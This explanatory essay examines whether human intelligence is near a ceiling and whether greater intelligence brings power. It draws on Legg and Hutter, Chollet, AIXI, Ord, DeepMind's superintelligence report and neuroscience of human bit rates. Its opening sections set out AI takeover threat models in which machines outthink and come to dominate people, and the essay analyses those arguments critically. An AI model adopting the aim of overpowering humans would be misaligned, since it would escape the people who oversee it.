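# Is human intelligence near a ceiling, and how much power does greater intelligence bring?

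## What the two questions ask, and the terms they need

Most arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe depend on whether human intelligence is near a ceiling and how much power greater intelligence brings. These arguments tend to begin with other animals. A well-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Power of Intelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects human extinction if companies build smarter-than-human AI with anything like present methods. It opens five million years ago, among predators with teeth and claws and prey with shells, horns and venom. The human brain, three pounds of wet grey tissue, does not look dangerous beside them, but humans came out on top. In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, recalls that the gorilla's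 ancestors gave rise to the line that led to humans some ten million years ago, and asks how gorillas feel about that now. He attributes human control over other species to human intelligence.

MIRI's position statement, *The Problem*, holds that AI progress will not stop at human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, computer memory can far exceed a brain's, and evolution has only begun to explore the possible designs for a general intelligence. If people dominate gorillas because they are more intelligent, and machines can become much more intelligent than people, then machines could come to dominate people.

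That conclusion needs two premises. The first, room, is that there are levels of ability well above the human one. The second, conversion, is that a thinker with the extra ability can turn it into control over events, even if it starts with no money, allies or legal standing. A person can accept either premise and reject the other, and Grace (2022) does roughly that in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She guesses that there is a lot of room above human performance, though she doesn't think this is obvious. But she knows of no reason to believe that an advantage in intelligence must eventually beat advantages in money, social standing, allies or trustworthiness.

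| | Extra intelligence brings much power | Extra intelligence brings little power |
|---|---|---|
| **Much room above humans** | Machines could outthink people and get their way against resistance. This is the case that risk writers make. | Machines could find proofs and plans beyond any human, while money, law and slow experiments limit what comes of them. |
| **Little room above humans** | The ablest people already hold most of the advantage there is. Machines could match them, and pull ahead only by being faster or more numerous. | Machines replace skilled labour, and those who already hold money and office decide what happens. |

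Both answers are matters of degree and may differ between kinds of task. They also don't settle what a machine would aim at. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists the claim that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity separately from the claim that it would want something with that side effect. Room and conversion bear on the first claim.

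### What intelligence means

The definition of intelligence that AI researchers quote most often is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions and drew out what they had in common. The range matters because, as they point out, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable chess player if someone changed the rules, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer built for chess, would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

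They then turned the phrase into a formula. An agent π acts in an environment μ, which sends back observations and rewards, and the total reward in any environment can never exceed 1. Write V(π, μ) for the total reward that the agent can expect there. Its intelligence is the weighted sum over all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. This weighting applies Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions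 in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without a weighting of this kind, though, the formula yields no single score.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects instead that performance scores mix up ability with preparation, because an engineer with unlimited training data can give a machine almost any level of skill. We can infer intelligence from a person's skill at chess because they had to learn the game with a general-purpose mind, but we can't infer it from the skill of a program built for chess. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. He designed a set of abstract puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure it. Long before, the psychologist Herbert Woodrow had similarly called intelligence "the capacity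 to acquire capacity". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

The choice between the two definitions affects what counts as evidence that intelligence can exceed the human level. A program that becomes the world's best Go player by playing millions of games against itself shows that human Go skill was not the maximum. On Chollet's definition, that result would not count, but a system that learned Go from fewer games than a gifted child needs would.

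IQ, the most familiar measure of intelligence, is of little use here. The original intelligence quotient was a child's mental age divided by their real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern tests instead rank people, fitting their scores to a bell curve with an average of 100 and, in the United States, a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 means scoring higher than about 98% of the comparison group, not being 30% more intelligent than average. On this scale, a score of about 195 corresponds to a rarity of one in eight billion, roughly the number of people alive. An IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average, and it has no defined meaning because there is no one to compare with. Legg and Hutter set IQ aside because machines may differ from one another in intelligence by many orders of magnitude,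 which a ranking within a human population cannot express.

Some critics doubt that "more intelligent than humans" means anything. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that it doesn't, because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, but that does not help the chimpanzees. Russell's reply refutes the claim that comparison requires a single scale. It also assumes that intelligence is what left chimpanzees at human mercy, which is the conversion premise again. Yudkowsky and Soares make a milder point in *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, from their book's online supplement. If one sibling is better at one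 thing and the other is better at two thousand, they argue, it is silly to insist that the two are equal.

### A definition that answers the question too early

In May 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described being asked what intelligence was (Patel 2026, *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*). He gave the usual answer, the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that didn't make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

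Once intelligence means getting what you want, it is true by definition that more intelligence brings more power, and there is nothing left to investigate. Patel also tried the opposite definition, skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes, and found that it fits the powerful badly: physicists do not run the world. (His own view is that power comes mostly from authority and trust.)

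Legg and Hutter's full definition is less exposed to the trap than the short version people repeat. It averages performance over many environments, and a dictator's career is one run through one environment. They give an example that separates success from intelligence. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes every time, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in round thirteen. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive.

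Yudkowsky and Soares have drawn the same complaint as Patel. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, also from the book's supplement, defines intelligence as the work of predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen outcome. A critic argues in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* that this definition assumes its conclusion. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps predicts a journey time but cannot clear the traffic. The criticism is fair if "steering" means steering the world. It is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares's own example of Stockfish, a chess program that steers a chessboard better than any person but has no influence beyond it. Stockfish's skill at choosing moves is separate from the range of moves available to it.

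Keeping these terms separate leaves the question open. Intelligence is the ability to solve varied problems, and to learn to solve new ones, from given information. Knowledge, resources and authority are separate from intelligence, and two equally intelligent people can have very different amounts of them. Power is the ability to bring about large effects in the world, including against opposition. The boundary between intelligence and other advantages is not perfectly sharp. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an essay on what makes individuals powerful, counts a good part of charm as social intelligence, which seems right, but a famous surname or the command of an army is clearly not intelligence.

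With the terms separated, the second question is about returns to intelligence, meaning how much a result improves when intelligence rises and everything else stays fixed. A reader of *the mistake of conflating intelligence* asked whether Trump would be more effective at achieving his goals with ten more IQ points. That question has an answer, even if nobody can run the experiment. Whether Trump is more powerful than a physicist is a different question, because the two also differ in office, fame and money.

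### Three kinds of ceiling

A ceiling is a level of ability that a thinker cannot pass. Physics sets one kind, because no signal travels faster than light and computation takes energy. The thinker's design sets another kind. For example, people can hold only a few digits in mind at once, but no law of nature requires that of a thinker. The task itself sets a third kind, which applies to every thinker, however well built.

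Human brains might be close to the best that evolution could do with neurons and a skull, and still be very far below what physics allows, so confusing the two limits leads to bad inferences. In a research summary reproduced in *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (Conn, 2015), Daniel Dewey thought that physics and computational complexity impose limits, but that human brains, and even whole societies of them, are probably far from reaching them. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, also think it unlikely that AI will level off at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems working together are counted. They add that a system far above human level would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

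Task ceilings are easiest to see in games. Grace uses the word "headroom" for the gap between human performance on a task and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because a child can learn to play perfectly and even the most powerful computer could only draw against that child. Go turned out to have a great deal. According to MIRI, within a year Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest, and AlphaGo Zero passed every human player after three days of training without any human games. These results put a lower bound on the headroom in Go, but the ceiling is unknown because nobody has worked out what perfect play looks like.

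Some tasks have little headroom because the information needed to do better isn't available. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins. With fair coins, even a genius can do no better than guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. The other half is irreducible error, the error left to any forecaster when the available information does not determine the outcome. Forecasting the weather a month ahead may be partly like this, so a task that is hard for humans does not always have room for improvement.

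Headroom in skill can also differ from headroom in value. Grace points out that forks are already about 95% as good as forks can be, so even a designer of unlimited talent could not make one worth twice as much. In a contest, a small gain in skill can bring a large gain in value, since a slightly better lawyer may win the whole case. Yet if both sides hire better lawyers, the result may be the same as before. Whether machines could defeat people in a contest therefore depends on their skill relative to people's.

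### Better thinking, faster thinking and more thinkers

"More intelligent" can mean three things. A thinker may have better thoughts, finding ideas that a weaker one would miss at any speed. It may have the same thoughts in less time. Or there may be many copies of it working at once. The third has no human equivalent, because an operator can copy an AI system with everything it has learned, whereas a second human expert takes decades to train. Genewein and colleagues expect digital systems to improve in all three ways as computing power grows. They also note that running more copies of a model does not make any one copy more intelligent, though a well-organised group might be far more capable collectively.

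Thinking faster or running more copies can make up for lower-quality thinking when a task allows trial and error, so a mediocre thinker can open a combination lock by trying a billion combinations. They can't make up for it when every copy lacks the same necessary idea. A bottleneck is a step that more intelligence does not speed up much, such as waiting for patients' bodies to respond in a clinical trial or for an office to issue a building permit. MIRI's figure of ten million compares the speed of a transistor with that of a neuron. Since a brain runs billions of neurons at the same time, the figure does not mean that a machine thinks ten million times faster than a person, and bottlenecks are a further reason not to assume that it gets things done at that rate.

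The usual definitions of superintelligence combine all three improvements. Genewein and colleagues require a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They allow the system to consist of millions of instances, so it could meet that standard without having any thought beyond the reach of the best human mind. Even if no thinker could be much better at physics than the best physicists, a million copies of a machine at their level, each running a hundred times as fast, would outproduce every physics department on Earth on problems where thinking was the slowest step.

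## What theory says about upper limits on intelligence

Anyone who accepts the Legg–Hutter score as a measure of intelligence has already accepted a ceiling. The score is a weighted sum of expected rewards. No environment pays out more than 1 in total and the weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. Marcus Hutter, one of the two researchers behind the score, had earlier defined the agent that gets the highest score there is, and called it AIXI:

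Υ(AIXI) = max over π of Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

K(μ) is again the length of the shortest program for environment μ, V(π, μ) is agent π's expected reward in μ, and "max over π" means the best score any agent could get. Intelligence has an upper limit on this definition, but working out how far below it people are is much harder.

### The agent at the top of the scale

AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives the simpler ones more weight. If two programs, 10 and 13 bits long, both fit everything it has observed, the shorter one gets eight times the weight. If the next observation contradicts the shorter program, its weight drops to zero and the longer one counts for more. AIXI then works out the reward that each possible plan would bring under every surviving hypothesis, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest weighted average. It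 explores only when the knowledge gained is likely to bring more reward later than it gives up by exploring. Genewein and colleagues note that another agent may do better in a particular environment, but that no agent does better on the weighted average.

No computer, however large, can run AIXI. To find the shortest program that fits the data, it would have to determine which programs eventually stop and which run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes a procedure whose output eventually settles on AIXI's action, though nobody can ever be sure that it has settled. He thought the best agent achievable in practice would be at least as intelligent as any other agent that keeps to a given time limit per decision, but would need some constant multiple of that time. Genewein and colleagues add that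 brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power to improve at a steady rate.

A more awkward problem for placing humans on the scale is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Usually this hardly matters, because a translator between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits. But Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that it matters a great deal for AIXI. They constructed a language in which a very short program describes a world that punishes any departure from one fixed routine with zero reward forever. An AIXI that uses this language sticks to the routine as long as it expects even a small reward from it, so it never finds out that the punishment isn't real. Its score in an ordinary language can be close to the minimum. By the same method, one can construct a language in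 which any given agent that a computer could simulate scores close to the maximum.

These languages are contrived, but Leike and Hutter saw no near prospect of settling which language is the natural one. Until someone does, a claim that humans are at 30% or 90% of the maximum has no definite meaning.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter doubted that people are near-optimal at achieving their goals, but he could not rule it out, partly because behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to suit people's real goals. He argued that dogs are more intelligent than worms, and humans more intelligent than dogs, and that the difference in each case is not merely speed. He knew of no good argument that this series ends with humans, so he expected that greater intelligence is possible.

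### Where a machine could stop

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, mainly because of its hardware. A digital system can take in several books in seconds. More computing power lets it think faster and hold more in working memory. An operator can move it to a better computer, and its copies can share what they learn directly instead of through speech.

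These advantages over brains grow as computers improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on it 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of the algorithms threefold. Together, these increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year, which they round down to ten. Ten such years would bring a ten-billion-fold increase. For each copy of an AI system running today, there could then be more copies than there are people alive. The trend may not last, and much of the growth might go toward more copies rather than better ones. Still, AI ability would stop at the human level only if there were a barrier at exactly that level, and nothing about digital hardware suggests one.

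The same report lists six limits that hold for any thinker:

| Limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Physics | Signals faster than light, erasing information without spending energy, unlimited memory in a finite space |
| Real time | Speeding up experiments that no simulation can replace, such as those on living organisms or economies |
| Physical manipulation | Building things instantly, or arranging matter in every way that logic permits |
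| Ignorance | Predicting or controlling what nobody can observe precisely enough |
| Complexity | Solving every large problem in a practical amount of time |
| Logic | Settling every mathematical question, or deciding for every program whether it will stop |

All of these limits apply to people too, so none of them is a reason to think that human intelligence is near a ceiling. They also don't settle most specific questions about what greater intelligence could achieve. Genewein and colleagues concede that nobody can tell from such a list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

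One obstacle they discuss, which co-author Alexander Lerchner calls the abstraction barrier, could hold a single AI system close to the human level. Today's models learn mainly from concepts that people have already formed. A model trained only on the science known before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. It would have to form new concepts from raw observations and check them by experiment, which is slow. But no single scholar of 1650 would have reached general relativity from those books either, since it took a civilisation centuries to get there. If the barrier exists, it limits what a system can learn from human text, and a different way of training might remove it.

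Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, keeps limits of this sort apart from limits on intelligence itself. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes six ceilings at which it could stop:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, and could lose a game that started out unbalanced enough.
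- **Resources.** The solar system has one star out of the galaxy's 200 billion, so a mind that needed more energy than one star gives would be a long time coming.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power.
- **Training data.** The data may lack the information needed for some skills, especially information that nobody puts into words.
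- **The starting point.** The first system in the loop may not be good enough to keep it going.

Ord complains that people often assume the loop would run until it reached the limit of intelligence itself, and then picture the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and take a halt in AI progress as a sign that intelligence has reached its limit. If progress stopped next year, the cause might be the limits of silicon or neural networks, or a shortage of data, and minds far above the human level could still be possible.

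### Making the ball rounder

The best-known recent argument for a nearby ceiling comes from François Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In a March 2026 post, which Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he called intelligence a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compared increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, since polishing a nearly round ball changes little. Chollet granted that clever people are not quite at the bound, and that machines will also have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thought people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

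He is right that skill gained per unit of input has an upper bound, because learning anything requires some information. For learning from data alone, theorists know the optimal method, Solomonoff induction, which AIXI uses to make its predictions. Suppose that some program generates a string of ones and zeros. Leike and Hutter report that Solomonoff induction makes no more wrong predictions about the string than there are bits in the shortest such program. If that program is 500 bits long, the predictor makes at most about 500 mistakes, even over a billion digits.

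But people may be far below the bound on efficiency. Nobody has measured people against Solomonoff induction, and nobody could do so exactly, because it is incomputable. Towell cites human scores of about 85% on Chollet's puzzles as evidence that people are near the optimum, but those scores show only that people are good at puzzles of a kind that a person thought up, not how few examples the best possible learner would need.

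How close a system seems to a ceiling also depends on how its performance is measured. Ord compares the percentage of answers a system gets right with the average time it runs between failures. A system that improves from 99% to 99.99% has gained less than one percentage point, but it now makes one mistake in 10,000 steps instead of one in 100. In a plan of 1,000 steps that must all go right, the weaker system succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts and the better one about nine times in ten. Chollet's ball comparison fits tasks that people value by the percentage, but where one error ruins the whole task, the last small gain in accuracy may be worth more than all the earlier gains.

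Towell accepts that people are close to the bound on learning from few examples, but objects that this covers only some kinds of problem. Part of the objection rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, that no algorithm beats all others across every possible problem. This part is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem gives equal weight to all conceivable problems, including those with no pattern to find, and the real world is full of patterns. A more modest version of the objection is convincing. Human thinking evolved for problems like keeping track of a few companions or planning a few steps with a tool, so there is no reason to expect it to be as good at problems in which thousands of quantities interact at once.

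### Errors that no forecaster can remove

Even a perfect learner can't extract information that isn't there. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, build their case for a nearby ceiling on this. They think that in relatively few real-world tasks are human limitations so serious that AI can race past people, as it did in chess. In many others they see a high irreducible error, and they believe that people already perform close to that limit. One of their predictions was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections. (A reply on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, counts their forecasting predictions among those already falsified or soon to be.)

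Suppose that, given everything anyone can find out, an event has a 70% chance of happening. The best strategy is to predict that it will happen, which is right 70% of the time. No forecaster, however intelligent, can beat this over many such events. Moderate mistakes about the probability also make forecasts only slightly worse. A common way to grade forecasts is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who correctly says 70% averages 0.21, while one who wrongly says 60% averages 0.22. Greater intelligence could remove only 0.01 of the second forecaster's error, because the rest is irreducible.

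Much depends, though, on whether 70% is the best anyone can do. Suppose 100 events all look like 70% chances to the experts, who predict that every one will happen and get about 70 right. A better analyst, reading the same files, can tell that 75 of the events have a 90% chance and the other 25 have a 10% chance. The expected number of events that happen is still 70, but by predicting that the 75 will happen and the 25 won't, the analyst gets about 90 right. Some of the error that looked irreducible came from a pattern the experts had missed. If all the best human forecasters do about equally well, we can't tell from their scores alone whether they have reached the limit or are all missing the same pattern.

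Chaos creates irreducible error even in systems that follow exact laws, because small errors in measuring the present grow until the forecast is worthless. If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, since the error grows back to its original size in about ten doublings (2^10 is 1,024). Measuring a million times more precisely extends it by about 40 days. Greater intelligence may help even less than better instruments, since thinking harder about the same measurements does not make them more precise. A better thinker could improve the model or see what is worth measuring, but the same doubling of errors would soon limit those gains too.

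Ord lists the difficulty of predicting chaotic systems, and systems driven by other agents' choices, among the limits that even an optimal reasoner might face. But chaos limits prediction more than it limits control. Nobody can predict which way a pencil balanced on its point will fall, but a machine that tracks the pencil and keeps nudging it can hold it upright. Someone who can correct course frequently can often get the result they want without a long-range forecast.

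Small advantages can also compound. Suppose better judgement raises the chance of winning an even bet from 50% to 51%. The difference is hardly noticeable over one bet, but over 1,000 independent bets the better judge wins more than half about 73% of the time, and over 10,000 bets about 98% of the time. Similarly, Hutter suggests that among agents all close to the theoretical maximum, a tiny lead might decide which one survives. He compares them to sprinters separated by a split second, but admits the analogy is weak.

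A small edge adds up to a large gain only if there are many bets, the edge lasts, and opponents keep playing. A trader or an advertiser may meet all three conditions. A general planning one invasion has a single bet, and a 51% chance of winning it leaves a 49% chance of losing. Irreducible error therefore protects people more in rare, decisive events than in activities that repeat thousands of times.

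### Could a person understand anything, given time?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch made a stronger version of Chollet's point about external tools. He argued that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. His argument draws on the theory of computation, which says that a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program step by step. If thinking is a kind of computation, a person could in principle carry out any thought that a superintelligence could have. The two would differ only in speed and memory, which tools can supply.

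Versions of this argument on internet forums add that the evolutionary step from animals to humans was a change in kind, and that no further step of that sort is possible. Nobody can teach an ant to carry out an arbitrary program, but people can learn to, and they invented the idea of a program. On this view, a superintelligence would differ from a person only in speed and memory.

However, a person can carry out a program without understanding it. Someone who followed the instructions of the chess program Stockfish by hand would play better than any grandmaster without knowing why the moves were good. Deutsch's claim is about explanations, so the fact that people can imitate any computer does not prove it.

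They would also play very slowly. An ordinary computer performs a billion simple steps in about a second or less, while a person doing one step per second without sleep would need almost 32 years. An answer that arrives after 32 years is useless in a negotiation or a war, even if it is the same answer under the theory of computation. Even a weak computer can also be universal. A home computer from the 1980s is universal if someone keeps supplying it with memory, and nobody thinks it was close to the best possible computer.

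Working memory raises a different difficulty. Towell points out that a notebook stores facts but doesn't increase the number a person can think about together, which Towell puts at about seven. If a problem involves 500 quantities and its solution depends on some group of seven, there are about 1.5 quadrillion possible groups. Checking them all at one per second would take about 47 million years.

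Towell's further claim, that people cannot see patterns that appear in no group of seven even with perfect notes, is too strong. Suppose a lamp lights when an even number of 500 switches are on. Knowing the positions of any seven switches, or even any 499, does not help predict whether the lamp is lit. Yet a child who knows the rule can work it out by counting the switches that are on. Good methods break some problems into steps small enough for a human mind, but someone has to find the method first, and not every problem has one that people can use.

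Towell's main example is protein folding. A protein's shape depends on simultaneous interactions among all the units in its chain. Even with supercomputers, biologists failed for decades to predict these shapes reliably. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, then succeeded in a way that no human can follow. A defender of universality can answer that AlphaFold is a human tool because people built it, but if AI systems count as human tools, people can never fall behind them. Genewein and colleagues see the same problem in defining superintelligence, because humans could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and asking it for the answer. A meaningful comparison between humans and AI systems therefore has to exclude those systems from the tools that humans can use.

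Hutter suggested a cleaner test of whether people are close to the upper bound on intelligence. If they were, faster minds would differ from them only in speed and in the information they had, so people could record a society of such minds, play it back in slow motion and follow what was going on. Hutter thought it unlikely that people are that close. The universality argument may still be correct that people could eventually understand whatever a machine discovers, with enough explanation. But it does not follow that they would discover it themselves, or understand it in time to act.

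### What computational complexity limits

Computational complexity is the study of how the time or memory a problem requires grows with the problem's size. Some people argue from it that extra intelligence must soon stop helping. Suppose a planner wants the best combination of projects and can only find it by trying every combination. Each extra project doubles the number of combinations, so 40 projects allow about a trillion. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more projects in the same time.

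Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that when many variables interact in a real-world decision, there are too many possible outcomes for any physical computer to map and evaluate. This is a good argument that no machine could always make the perfect choice. But people can't evaluate every outcome either. They rely on experience and rules of thumb, and Heylighen says that language models pick up a sense of what is relevant from human text. A better thinker can have better shortcuts like these, and the argument sets no limit on how good they can be.

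Complexity gives firm protection against even a highly intelligent attacker when a problem has no shortcuts. A random 256-bit encryption key has about 10^77 possible values, and no amount of intelligence makes one guess better than another. But an attacker may avoid guessing by finding a flaw in the encryption method or persuading someone to hand over the key.

Most complexity results are also limited in scope. Many describe the worst case, but a problem that is intractable in the worst case can be easy in most cases that arise in practice. Many concern exact solutions, but a delivery firm can accept a route 1% longer than the best one. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computing than the worst case would require. The results also describe what happens as problems grow without limit. Ord observes that this kind of analysis would no longer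 apply if it covered only inputs small enough to fit in the observable universe, though he still finds it very useful.

Some of the supposed limits are conjectures. Nobody has proved that there are problems whose solutions are quick to check but slow to find (the P versus NP question). In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted a widely used assumption of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof.

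Chess shows that the limits set by computational complexity can be far above human ability. A player could play perfectly by searching every line to the end of the game, but that computation is far too large for any real machine. Hutter thought that the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. Chess programs beat every human while searching only a tiny fraction of the possible lines.

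## What biology says about the limits of the human brain

The human brain has tighter limits than physics and logic impose on every thinker, and biologists have measured many of these limits. According to Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, the brain has more than 85 billion neurons. Roughly 100 trillion connections, called synapses, link them. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single high-end AI chip draws about 1,000. Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, called spikes, and a typical neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, fires only a few times a second.

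The fastest nerve fibres carry a spike at about 100 metres per second, so a signal takes about a millisecond to cross 10 centimetres of brain. Signals in a wire travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, two million times faster, and cover the same distance in half a nanosecond. A signal could cross a computer 200 kilometres wide in the time the fastest nerve fibre needs to carry one across 10 centimetres of brain. Most fibres in the brain are thinner and slower. At one metre per second, the crossing takes a tenth of a second.

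People can hold about seven items in working memory in tasks like repeating back random digits, but only about four when they can't rehearse or group the items. Memory champions get round this limit by turning playing cards into imagined objects and placing them along a familiar route. Like a notebook, this technique helps them store a whole deck but not think about all 52 cards at once.

### Ten bits per second

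*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024. By comparison, the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

The estimate rests on a formula from information theory:

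I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is an observer's uncertainty, in bits, about what a person will do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the task and everything the person has done so far. If the person performs the task perfectly, H(A|C) is zero. Only differences that matter to the task count. For a typist, these include which key they hit but not small differences in how hard they hit it, which don't change the text.

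An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. A letter chosen at random would carry 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one, so the typist processes about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on that predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

People take in information slowly even when finger speed doesn't limit them. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. It has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9 bits per second, and another who memorised a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7.

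Some of the other figures that Zheng and Meister collected are higher, at 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Estimates also depend on how much predictability the analyst removes. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) gives about 39 bits per second for speech at the level of sounds, but about 13 at the level of words. Ten bits per second is therefore a rough average that could be off by a factor of several, but an error of that size hardly matters when the gap is a factor of a hundred million.

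A more serious dispute is about what the number leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer (2024) of *The New York Times* that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that the measure captures only the slowest and most compressed part of a larger system. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes a few decisions a second, while the spinal cord, the senses and practised habits handle the detail of each turn. Jiang considers it an open question whether the brain also runs a faster stream of plans that doesn't reach behaviour.

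The figure is also a poor measure of intelligence. A chess player who spends three minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or 0.03 bits per second. A program that plays far better also produces about 5 bits when choosing from the same moves. Chess skill depends on which move the player picks, and a bit rate doesn't measure that.

The estimate is more useful as evidence about the brain's design. A single neuron can transmit about 10 bits per second, the same rate as the whole person. Zheng and Meister point out that a simulated circuit of just 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of simple decision-making, and that the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies. Yet people pursue one line of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. Storage doesn't seem to be the limit. They estimate that the brain's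 synapses can store up to 50 terabytes, while a person who learned at 10 bits per second without sleeping for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

People may be limited to one train of thought at a time because nervous systems first evolved to steer an animal towards food. An animal is in only one place and can move in only one direction at a time, so it had no use for a thousand simultaneous plans. Zheng and Meister accept that this doesn't explain what enforces the limit today, and nobody has identified the part of the brain responsible. Until someone does, we can't rule out that the limit has some benefit, such as keeping a person's plans consistent. But neither the number of neurons nor the speed of each one seems to require it.

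Connecting brains to computers may not remove the limit. Zheng and Meister predict that even with a brain implant of the kind his company Neuralink makes, Elon Musk would communicate at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him just as well. Jiang expects real gains at first, especially for people whose nerves or muscles are damaged, but sees strong obstacles to speeding up human communication by orders of magnitude.

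### The least intelligent species that could build a civilisation

A brain only had to be good enough for the life its owner led. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded from this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans are probably the least intelligent biological species capable of starting a technological civilisation, and others have made the same argument. Suppose that intelligence rises slowly over millions of years, and that civilisation becomes possible once it passes some threshold. The first species to cross that threshold will build cities and computers while it is still only just above it, because culture changes far faster than genes. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, or roughly 480 generations, which is little time for evolution to make large changes to the brain.

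The fossil record casts doubt on the argument's assumption that individual ability held civilisation back. The earliest known members of our species lived about 300,000 years ago, and their brains were already about as large as ours. If they were intelligent enough to farm, something else delayed farming for some 12,000 generations. Farming then began independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which points to climate, population and accumulated knowledge rather than a sudden improvement in brains. Humans may still be fairly close to the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, but the timing does not support calling them the "least intelligent" species capable of it.

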